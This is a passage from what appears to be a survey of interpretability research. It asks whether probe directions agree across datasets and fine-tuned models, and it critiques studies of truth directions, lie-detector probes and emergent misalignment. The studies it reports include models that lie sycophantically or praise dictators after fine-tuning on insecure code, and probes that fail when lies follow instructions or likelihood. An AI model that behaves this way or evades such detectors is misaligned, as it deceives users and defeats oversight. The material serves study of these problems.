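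### Which disagreements count against a direction

As explained earlier, a low cosine between a probe and a mean difference matters little. Weak steering is not a reason to avoid using an accurate probe for measurement. A mean difference that detects a concept poorly, as in Gemma, is unsuitable as a score but may still suit other uses.

Disagreement on how to rank new texts is more serious when two probes from the same data agree on held-out examples. The properties these probes measure could not be told apart in the extraction data, so at least one probe measures something other than the concept. The same applies when a subspace works for the people or topics used to find it but fails for others. High leakage is evidence against the claim that one direction contains the concept, but not against using that direction to read the concept.

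Two extraction methods can agree partly because they use the same dataset. Suppose each method finds a direction of length 1 made of three perpendicular parts. Half of the squared length comes from the concept, 40% from whatever accompanied the concept in the dataset, and 10% from quirks of the method. Two methods applied to one dataset share the first two parts, so their directions have a cosine of 0.9. Two methods applied to unrelated datasets share only the concept part, so the cosine is 0.5. Adding a third or fourth method on the first dataset would produce more cosines of 0.9 without revealing that 40% of the squared length comes from the dataset.

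A second method is still an easy check on the 10%, and it can expose a bad regularisation setting or a principal component that captured text length. To learn about the 40%, a researcher has to use different texts and, if possible, different writers and labellers. An SAE latent can help if the researcher selects it with a different dataset from the one behind the mean difference and checks that it reappears in SAEs trained from other random initialisations.

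## Do truth directions from different datasets agree?

Researchers have to compare directions from different datasets to learn what a dataset adds to a direction. They have done this most often for truth, because true and false statements are easy to collect. The results range from near-perfect transfer to none, and researchers disagree about whether models have one truth direction, many separate ones, or a mixture.

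### Early evidence of transfer

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons, mixing "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y", and tested them on claims about Spanish vocabulary. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, every type of probe they tried was more than 95% accurate. The two sets of claims differ in subject and sentence structure, so this is good convergent evidence.

They also plotted the activations and found that the axes separating true from false align "often, but not always". For the two lists of number comparisons, these axes pointed in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model and in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that activations contain truth alongside features that match truth in one dataset and oppose it in another. One such feature would be whether the first number is larger. A probe trained on one list can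 use this feature, but the feature no longer predicts the label when the lists are combined. Training on both lists improved transfer to other datasets.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements and found that they transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to question answering. For the joined statements, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance. Their control with random weights is more convincing. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements about animals had an AUROC of 1.0, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were random, so the information comes from the model's training and not from the probe.

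Other probes did not transfer to new datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA that was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. When they trained on more than 40 datasets and tested on kinds of task absent from training, accuracy rose to about 70%. Adding different datasets helped much more than adding examples, and about ten examples per dataset were enough.

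Liu and colleagues take this as support for a universal boundary between true and false. But their probe combined outputs of attention heads from several layers, so it is not a single direction in the residual stream. For many of the text-generation datasets, GPT-4 wrote the false answers and the true ones came with the dataset, so the probe may have transferred partly by detecting GPT-4's writing.

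### Evidence for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that different tasks do not share a common truth direction. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and used another language model to judge whether Qwen's answers were correct. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict correctness from the activation at the end of the answer. Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between these and the biology or mathematics datasets.

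Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call this nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Ying and colleagues also found that plain cosines can be near zero even for probes that transfer well. The failures of transfer are therefore better evidence than the cosines that the directions disagree.

Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially. They then used labels from the seventh task to find the best combination of the other six tasks' probe vectors. This combination still did worse than the seventh task's own probe, so the best direction for a task lies at least partly outside the span of the other probes. All seven tasks could still share a component.

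Two of their other arguments are weaker. Adding the seven probe vectors together worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, and they reason that overlapping directions would have interfered. But vectors that point the same way reinforce each other, so this result fits aligned directions as well as orthogonal ones. They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the activation's dimensions, and found that most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their dimensions. But when several dimensions carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep only a few, and small differences in the data can determine which.

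Azizian and colleagues also used different labels from Marks and Tegmark, marking whether the model's own answer was right rather than whether a given statement was true. A probe trained on these labels could track the model's uncertainty, which may take a different form in arithmetic than in trivia. Their results are better evidence against a universal error detector than against a common direction for true statements.

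Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared mean differences between correct and hallucinated answers in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA and two collections of dialogue. The cosines between mean differences from different datasets ranged from 0.075 to 0.154. These values are above the average for random vectors but close to the 0.1 expected by chance at an effective dimension of 100.

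Lee and colleagues consider two explanations for the low cosines between datasets. The datasets may contain different kinds of error, each with its own direction, or the directions may reflect artefacts such as prompt templates and labelling conventions. To decide between them, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories. The mean differences from the halves had an average cosine of 0.849, about seven times the average between datasets. They conclude that different kinds of error are the main reason.

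But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format, a set of writers and a way of producing false answers, so artefacts would make their cosine high too. Another result in the same paper supports the explanation that directions differ because of how the answers were produced. In a pilot with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the direction from TruthfulQA's prewritten answers had a cosine of −0.095 with the direction from answers the model generated itself. The first direction had an AUROC of 0.477 on the generated answers, although a probe on the prewritten answers reached 0.943. Both directions came from the same benchmark, so a change of subject cannot explain the failure, but the model's own errors may differ in kind from the prewritten ones.

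Lee and colleagues rule out answer length as an artefact. Length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, and removing its effect changed the probes' AUROC by no more than 0.003. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers would need datasets with the same kind of error in different formats and different kinds of error in the same format.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are partly right. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis holds that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from one that works everywhere to ones that work for a single kind of truth. They tested it mainly in Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth:

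- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("99 < 100")
- fictional ("Peter Pan can fly")
- ethical (whether a described action is wrong)

For the first four kinds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and false versions of them, about 1,200 per kind, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand. Each claim appeared as the model's reply to a request for a fact. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset, and in these the user instead described an action and the reply called it wrong or not wrong.

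They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question, adding an expert's biography and answer. If the expert disagreed with the model's first answer and the model switched to the expert's, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the honest control, the expert gave the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot separate them by detecting agreement.

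For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, then counted true statements as lies because they go against what the user asked for. On these data, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations near 1. Ying and colleagues also added three existing tests of deception, for a total of ten datasets.

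Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the others, including between ethical and factual claims, which had different formats. However, Ying and colleagues had chosen the layer and type of probe that gave the best transfer among these five, which made agreement more likely.

On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0.55. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so it partly tracks literal truth, but with the opposite label. A probe that measured only literal truth would have scored near 0 in both tests, so the request to act dishonestly evidently changes how truth appears in the activations.

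The poor result for sycophantic lying may also come from the labels, which assume that the model still believes its first answer after reading the expert's. But a model that reads a confident answer from someone with a doctorate in the field may revise its estimate. Some of the "lies" would then be sincere, and a truth probe should not flag them. Ying and colleagues kept only questions on which the model was initially confident, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

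Finally, they trained one probe on all ten datasets. It did about as well on each dataset as the probe trained on that dataset alone. They conclude that a general truth direction exists, even though probes trained on single datasets do not find it.

### What poor transfer and a good joint probe can show

Ying and colleagues are right that poor transfer does not disprove a common direction. Suppose that in dataset A, true statements differ from false ones by 1 unit along a common axis and by 3 units along an axis specific to A. In dataset B, they differ by 1 unit along the common axis and by 3 along an axis specific to B. The axes are perpendicular, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 along each. With the axes in the order common, A, B, the mean differences are

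Δ_A = (1, 3, 0) and Δ_B = (1, 0, 3)

The direction from A ranks A's statements with an AUROC of 0.99. On B, only the common axis helps, and noise along A's axis hides most of that benefit, so the AUROC falls to 0.59. The common axis by itself would have an AUROC of 0.76 on both datasets, but a researcher who saw only the drop to 0.59 might wrongly conclude that they have nothing in common.

The reverse inference, from a good joint probe to a common direction, also fails. The mean difference over both datasets is the average of the two vectors, (1, 1.5, 1.5), and it has an AUROC of 0.95 on each. Now remove the common axis, so that the datasets have nothing in common. The average becomes (0, 1.5, 1.5) and still has an AUROC of 0.93 on each:

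| AUROC | With a common axis | Without a common axis |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from A, tested on A | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Direction from A, tested on B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Joint direction, tested on A or B | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The joint direction works in the second case because A's true and false statements have the same average along B's axis, and vice versa. Adding the two directions therefore introduces only some extra noise. The model would have two unrelated signals for truth, and the probe would combine them.

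Finding one direction that separates true from false statements in every dataset becomes harder with more datasets, but not by much if each signal is strong. If each of k datasets has its own unrelated axis, with a gap of D standard deviations between true and false, the joint direction has a gap of D/√k on each dataset. For ten datasets, a joint AUROC of 0.95 requires D to be about 7.4. In their later paper on the covariance-weighted cosine, Ying and colleagues report gaps of more than 20 along each dataset's best direction. The true gaps are probably smaller, because they were computed on training data, with many more dimensions than examples in most datasets. But with a gap of 20, the joint direction for ten datasets would still have a gap of 6.3 on each, which gives an AUROC of almost exactly 1.

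We would therefore expect the joint probe to perform well with or without a general truth direction. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence for a general direction, at least for those five, because a probe trained on definitions could not have learned a separate axis for fiction.

A probe can also fail to transfer when the model does have the information. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on statements about which of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The activations do separate true from false five-city statements, but along a direction that the first probe did not find.

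### Isolating general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues used erasure to look for directions at both ends of the spectrum. Their procedure, Stratified INLP, builds on iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a probe, removes its direction from every activation, trains another probe on what remains, and so on, so that each new direction is perpendicular to the previous ones. The stratified version goes from general to specific:

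1. Train on all the datasets together and remove several directions in this way.
2. Repeat with smaller groups of datasets, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional ones.
3. Train on each dataset separately to find what is left.

The first general direction was 85% accurate on logical claims and 100% accurate on a test involving insider trading, and its accuracy on the other datasets fell in between. The next four directions also did well on every dataset. Removing a probe's direction often leaves most of the information in place, as it did with gender in BERT, so a single shift between true and false can yield a series of accurate perpendicular probes. The five directions therefore need not be separate representations of general truth.

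The directions from the last step were accurate on their own dataset and mostly near chance on the others. Ying and colleagues consider them evidence of information specific to one kind of truth, but a quirk of one dataset would produce the same result. For example, if Gemini tended to falsify definitions in a recognisable way, a probe could use that pattern to classify new definitions, but it would not work on anything else. It is also unclear how many shared directions were removed beforehand, since the main text gives 14 and the appendix 21 or 22.

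To study directions between the two extremes, they used LEACE to erase the information that predicts one kind of truth, then retrained the probes on the other datasets. Accuracy on the erased kind fell to chance, while the retrained probes still classified their own data perfectly. These probes transferred to some other kinds of truth but not to others. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased dataset and the training dataset. A single shared direction cannot explain this pattern, so the probes must rely on partly different information.

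Ying and colleagues also fitted a model in which every possible group of datasets can share its own set of directions. In the fitted model, directions shared by three to six datasets had the most capacity. With so many possible groups, another allocation might fit almost as well, so the exact numbers matter less than the selective failures.

### Steering with general and specific directions

In the same study, Ying and colleagues tested whether these directions affect a model's answers. They paired the correct answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a direction to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the change in the log-probability gap between the two answers.

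The specific directions widened the gap in favour of the correct answer by an average of 0.05, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These changed the odds by about 5% and 7%. Both effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

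Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be good for monitoring a model but poor for steering it. They acknowledge that their test was not neutral. Its questions are factual, like most of the data behind the specific directions, while the general direction also includes sycophancy. Steering with the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than steering with the general one.

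Both kinds of direction are also probe weights, which are filters and usually steer worse than mean differences. The general direction might have done better as a pattern, such as the average of the datasets' mean differences. So the experiment is weak evidence that the model doesn't use general truth information.

### How post-training changes agreement

Ying and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. They trained probes on four kinds of truth, leaving out ethical truth, and tested them on sycophantic lying. Before post-training, the AUROC was 0.74 in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Afterwards it was 0.59 in the smaller model and 0.62 in the larger one. The probe directions also became less similar to one another.

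Two Qwen models showed the same drop, but only with more strongly regularised probes, so the size of the effect depends on the probe as well as the model.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than the models they are built from. Their evidence is a correlation across a few models, and the 70-billion-parameter assistant gave in to the expert only 8.5% of the time. Truth directions that agree in a base model may not agree after post-training, so researchers need to repeat the comparison on the model that people will use.

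### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Training on many datasets and testing on one that played no part in training is more informative than a joint probe. In the earlier example, a direction averaged over k datasets has an AUROC on a new one of

Φ( 1 / √(2(1 + 9/k)) )

This value rises from 0.59 with one training dataset to 0.67 with six and 0.74 with 40, close to the common axis's 0.76. Without a common axis, it stays at 0.50 no matter how many datasets the researcher adds. Averaging cancels the dataset-specific parts of the directions because they differ between datasets, while the common part accumulates.

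Liu and colleagues found such a rise when they added datasets. Azizian and colleagues found a large drop when they left one task out, but in both versions of the example, a probe trained on other tasks does worse than the task's own probe, so it is more informative to check whether performance stays above chance. In one experiment, their probes for unseen tasks accepted 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones, averaged over tasks. Guessing would accept both at the same rate, so some information does carry over. It isn't enough for practical use, because the method with the lowest rate of false acceptances, 9%, accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

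Reversing the labels of some datasets is an easy control for a joint probe. If the datasets share no direction, the probe can reverse its weights for those datasets and do just as well. In the example without a common axis, the AUROC is 0.93 whether or not B's labels are reversed. With a common axis, it falls from 0.95 to 0.93 because the common parts cancel. The difference is small when the specific signals are strong, so the test works best after removing them or with many datasets. Running it on the ten datasets of Ying and colleagues would show whether sycophantic lying shares a direction with the other kinds of falsehood.

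Researchers can also vary the kind of truth and the format independently, for example by presenting definitional, fictional and mathematical claims each as bare statements, multiple-choice answers and the model's own replies. A direction for truth should carry over between formats as well as between kinds of claim. A direction that carries over only between datasets with the same format probably reflects the format. Even a direction that carries over between all the combinations might represent something that accompanies truth, such as how plausible a sentence sounds.

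## Is there one misalignment direction across fine-tuned models?

The comparisons of truth directions mostly used different datasets with the same model. Researchers have also compared directions across models fine-tuned on different data, most often to study emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, in which training a model on narrowly harmful examples makes it behave badly much more widely. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may praise dictators or recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions.

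If fine-tuning on many kinds of harmful data produced the same direction, that would be convergent evidence that the direction represents misalignment, and one detector might work for all such models. Whether the directions match depends largely on how different the kinds of data are.

### How to take a direction from a misaligned model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Many of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a compact update to them.

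One way to get a misalignment direction is to compare a fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this with three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. They took a misaligned and an aligned answer to each of 50 questions, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens, and computed the mean difference between the two kinds of answer.

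Another way is to run the same questions through the fine-tuned model and the original, then take the difference between their activations. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) did this for four small models fine-tuned on insecure code. The difference contains everything the training changed, which could include answer length or a habit of writing code. Syed also trained one of the models on secure code instead and found no separation from the original model, with an effect size of 0.0. This is surprising, because any further training should move the activations a little, so the control is worth repeating.

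### The evidence for one direction

The main case for a common direction comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned copies of one model on different harmful datasets and computed a mean-difference direction from each. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers.

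They also tested whether the direction affects behaviour by removing it, which means subtracting each activation's component along it. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. Soligo and colleagues noted that one effective direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation.

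Haseeb and Tahir looked for a common mechanism behind the directions. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the fine-tuned model's direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. Three random sets of five from the 368 heads would share only 0.0009 heads on average (5³/368²).

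They then replaced each model's top five heads with the original model's versions. Misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers left the rates at 34%, 55% and 43%. The test had only nine questions, but each of the three selected sets reduced misaligned answers more than all ten random sets did.

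### Changing the format of the data

The medical, financial and sports datasets behind these results share a format as well as harmful content. In each, a user asks for advice and the assistant gives a bad answer in prose. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how much of the agreement depends on this format. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo-3.1 and Qwen2.5, on data that included insecure code and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic data as requests to complete a function, keeping the content the same.

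| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
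| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The Qwen rows follow the layout that Campbell and Fiske recommended. Agreement is 0.80 when the datasets share a format but differ in content, and only 0.46 when they share content but differ in format. It disappears when both differ. Format accounts for more of the agreement than content does, as method did in the classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty.

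Behaviour shows a similar pattern. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread easily between subjects when the task stayed the same, but much less between tasks. For instance, models trained on bad tutoring were far more misaligned on tutoring questions in any subject than models trained on bad critiques.

Li and colleagues also removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. This raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. A detector or fix built from one model could therefore fail or do harm in another.

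The low cosine alone does not explain the increase. At a cosine of −0.04, removing one direction takes away only 0.16% of the other's squared length, so we would expect little change. Removal may cause the increase by setting every score along the direction to 0, which could be far from the usual score. For example, if aligned answers average −10 along the insecure-code direction and misaligned ones average −7, setting both to 0 pushes the activations well past the misaligned average. Replacing each score with the average for aligned answers would avoid this problem, and removing a random direction would show how much of the increase comes from disturbing the model in general.

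### Other explanations for the low agreement

Code-trained models may also yield poor estimates of a direction. Changing the format, from advice to code or from code to advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. With fewer misaligned answers, the average used to compute the direction is noisier, and noise pulls cosines towards zero. If a code-format model is hardly misaligned, we cannot use its direction to judge whether a second kind of misalignment exists. Split-half cosines for each direction would show how much of the drop from 0.80 to 0.46 is noise.

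Surface features of the answers could also affect the comparison. Syed found that after training on insecure code, between 37% and 66% of a model's answers to non-coding questions contained code or references to insecure code. A mean difference from such a model may partly reflect the difference between code and prose, which would lower its cosine with a direction from an advice model even if the two models shared a misalignment direction.

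The two main studies also differ in training method. Soligo and colleagues used LoRA, while Li and colleagues updated all the weights of their medical and insecure-code Olmo models. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that the choice of method can change the result. By Nadaf's account, LoRA on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model along a "misaligned persona" direction. Full fine-tuning on the same data did not move the model along that direction, and the cosine between the change in activations and the persona direction switched sign. The training method cannot explain everything, because Li and colleagues' medical and financial models still agreed at 0.77, but it may explain part of the disagreement over insecure code.

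Li and colleagues see emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the further a question's activation in the original model was from the average activation of the training prompts, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure probably overstates the relationship, since they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer. Still, models prompted to act evil showed no consistent trend, so fine-tuning doesn't seem equivalent to giving the model an evil character that it plays everywhere.

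### What the models have in common

The cosine between two models' misalignment directions is meaningful only if both models were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, because separately trained models don't use the same coordinates. But models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint also begin with the same representations of harm, advice and character. If fine-tuning amplifies something already in the checkpoint, two datasets may give the same direction for that reason. A shared direction is therefore evidence about that checkpoint, and another model might organise the same behaviour differently.

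Nadaf found a structure linked to misalignment in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before any harmful training. He ran the model on the same answers after a system prompt describing a reckless writer and after one describing a careful writer. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports and code. Removing this structure from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the structure to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing it during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have removed the general ability to play a bad character.

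The agreement between the four subjects is less convincing than these interventions. Nadaf measured it by the average squared cosine between subspaces, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The persona subspaces scored 0.513, or 657 times the value for random subspaces. But a comparison of writing styles scored 0.801, and a comparison of topics scored 0.455, about 580 times the random value. The persona prompts also used the same sentence for every subject, changing only the description, and a shared framing can produce agreement by itself. Nadaf argues that style scores high because formal writing looks much the same in every subject, and shows that only 18% of the shared persona subspace lies within the style one. This small overlap distinguishes persona from style, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.513 comes from the shared sentence.

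Haseeb and Tahir's three directions share even more. Each was computed with a different version of one model, but all three come from the same 100 answers, which the medical model generated. The original model might give nearly the same direction for those answers without any harmful training. The experiments in which Haseeb and Tahir replaced heads are better evidence because they measured freely generated answers, but all three models were trained on bad advice in the same format.

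### When agreement may reflect harmful text

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, studied six fine-tuned versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A judge model rated the harmfulness of their answers to 350 questions, and the researchers computed a direction from harmless to harmful answers in each model. The cosines between these directions were 0.65 to 0.81 among the medical, financial and sports models, 0.81 between the models trained on bad legal and security advice, and 0.70 to 0.72 between the medical model and those two.

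Despite this agreement, the models described themselves differently. When asked which of two descriptions of AI systems they resembled, the medical, financial and sports models chose the misaligned one in at least 96% of runs. The legal, security and insecure-code models always chose the aligned one, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 65–97% of the questions. Within each model, the direction for harmful answers was almost perpendicular to the direction for misaligned self-descriptions.

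The shared direction may therefore represent harmful text rather than a changed character. An aligned model also needs to represent whether text is harmful, at least to avoid writing it. This would explain why classifiers trained on one model's harmful answers worked above chance on every other model, including the one trained on insecure code. Running the original model on the same answers would test this explanation. If it gives the same direction, the agreement between fine-tuned models is weak evidence about what fine-tuning changed. Directions for quite different behaviours can also share a single axis, which is another reason not to rely on agreement alone.

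### Comparing models from different sources

In a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared directions from six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, made by three groups. The directions from two models trained on bad medical advice by different groups had a cosine similarity of 0.85. The similarity was 0.75 between a model trained on financial advice and one trained on sports advice. It was 0.41 between a model trained on malicious data and one trained on answers that were helpful but contained swearing. Across these three clusters, the cosines were near zero or negative, such as −0.24 between medical advice and swearing. Hunter concludes that there are several independent kinds of misalignment.

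The medical result is the most useful because both groups found it using different code and training runs. However, they trained on the same kind of data, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard it is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. The near-zero agreement between the medical and financial advice directions is harder to interpret, since other studies found 0.65 or more. Hunter used a different base model and took each direction from the layer where it steered best, which varied between models. Comparing vectors from different layers can lower their cosine even if the models represent misalignment in the same way.

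Hunter also found that directions from the swearing and malicious models had 57–64% steering effectiveness on models made by the group that produced the advice models. Directions from that group's models had 12–15% effectiveness on the swearing and malicious models. Nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore have similar effects, as earlier comparisons of steering vectors also found, so low cosine similarity doesn't prove that the mechanisms are independent.

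Syed's experiment separates the sources most fully, because its four models come from different developers. Syed fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and used it to transfer the misalignment direction. The direction from Google's Gemma reduced the number of Qwen answers containing code from 70 to 27 out of 115, slightly better than the 32 with Qwen's own direction. But random and perpendicular directions of the same length as the transferred ones worked about as well. Random directions matched to the length of Qwen's own direction had almost no effect, so the transferred directions may have worked only because they were long enough to disrupt the output. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the models share a misalignment direction. It also measured code in the answers rather than harm.

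### What the agreement is worth

Agreement between two directions is evidence that they represent a concept only to the extent that their sources differ in everything else. Any other shared feature, such as the format, the questions, the judge or the starting checkpoint, could explain the agreement. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, directions from the models that had least in common apart from misalignment had cosines near zero. So the results support a common direction among models trained on advice, or on conversation more broadly, but not yet one for misalignment in general.

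*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that rival accounts of emergent misalignment rest on different data, models and training setups, which makes it impossible to test them against each other. A better experiment would vary these factors independently:

- Train on several harmful subjects, with each one written both as advice and as code.
- Use both LoRA and full fine-tuning, with at least two random seeds.
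- Train matching models on harmless data in each format, and compute their directions against the original model in the same way.
- Check that every harmful model gives enough misaligned answers to estimate a direction, and report split-half cosines.
- Repeat the whole design in a second base model, and compare the patterns of agreement instead of the vectors themselves.

The harmless models provide a baseline for the 0.77 agreement. If directions from good medical advice and good financial advice also agree at about 0.77, then that agreement comes from learning to give advice. If they agree at 0.2, learning to give advice doesn't explain most of the 0.77, and misalignment becomes a much more plausible explanation.

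## Testing whether a score follows a neighbour concept

Agreement between directions, such as those from the misaligned models, cannot rule out that they all follow the same neighbour concept. To check for this, researchers can hold the target fixed, vary the neighbour and see whether the score moves:

1. Name the plausible neighbours.
2. Build or reweight data so that the target and the neighbour vary separately.
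3. Measure how much the score depends on the neighbour when the target is fixed.
4. Edit texts so that only the neighbour changes, and measure how far the score shifts.
5. Compare that shift with the effect of placebo edits, which change neither concept.

### Naming the neighbours and separating them from the target

Any attribute that accompanies the label in the extraction data is a candidate neighbour concept. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) named three for lie detectors in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*: the likelihood the model assigns to an answer, whether the answer matches the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and whether it complies with instructions. For each one, they built a test set in which the attribute accompanies false answers rather than true ones. For likelihood, they filled the prompt with wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that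 rewards wrong answers, so that the model favoured a false answer to the next question. Each of the eight existing probes they tested failed on at least one of the three sets.

A probe's mistakes can suggest further neighbour concepts to test. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, in the activations of an image classifier. For each object, they then trained a new probe to tell images that the original probe had wrongly accepted from ordinary images without the object. Although no training image contained the object, the new probes detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the original and new directions for an object was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets.

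Part of this agreement results from the researchers choosing images that the original probe had accepted. Some of the images may also contain a close relative of the object, such as a cow instead of a horse. Still, the result shows that a probe can reach most of the usual accuracy without any examples of its concept. For cars, visualisations of the original probe's direction suggested roads and vegetation as neighbour concepts.

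With a binary target T and a binary neighbour N, every example falls into one of four cells. Klein describes the correlation with one number, ρ, the share of examples where N = T, which is the same for T = 1 and T = 0. At ρ = 0.5 the two are unrelated, and at ρ = 0.9 they match as often as truth and likelihood did in the earlier example. If all four cells contain examples, researchers can separate the two concepts by giving each cell equal weight. If truth always coincides with the answer the prompt prescribes, two cells are empty and no weighting can separate the concepts, so researchers need new examples.

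### Computing the measures

Suppose a direction is meant to measure a restaurant review's opinion of the service, and the neighbour concept is its opinion of the food. A review can praise the service and criticise the food. The table gives made-up scores for eight reviews.

| Service (T) | Food (N) | Made-up scores of two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 2.0, 1.0 |
| Good | Bad | 1.2, 0.6 |
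| Bad | Good | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.4, −0.6 |

The direction correctly ranks 15 of the 16 pairs of a good-service and a bad-service review, so its AUROC is 0.94. In the one misranked pair, the good-service review scores 0.6 and the bad-service review scores 0.8. If the test data had ρ = 0.9, pairs like this would be as rare as in the truth example, and the AUROC would be above 0.99.

Leakage at fixed target measures how well the score predicts the neighbour among examples with the same target value:

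leakage = ½ ( |A₁ − 0.5| + |A₀ − 0.5| )

A₁ is the AUROC with which the score predicts good food among the good-service reviews, and A₀ is the AUROC among the bad-service reviews. Among the good-service reviews, 2.0 is above both 1.2 and 0.6, and 1.0 is above only 0.6, so A₁ is 3/4. A₀ is also 3/4. The leakage is therefore 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 0.5.

Fixing the target matters because even a pure service score predicts food when the two are correlated. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that the target alone predicts the neighbour with an AUROC of

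½ + |β|/2, where β = P(T = 1 | N = 1) − P(T = 1 | N = 0)

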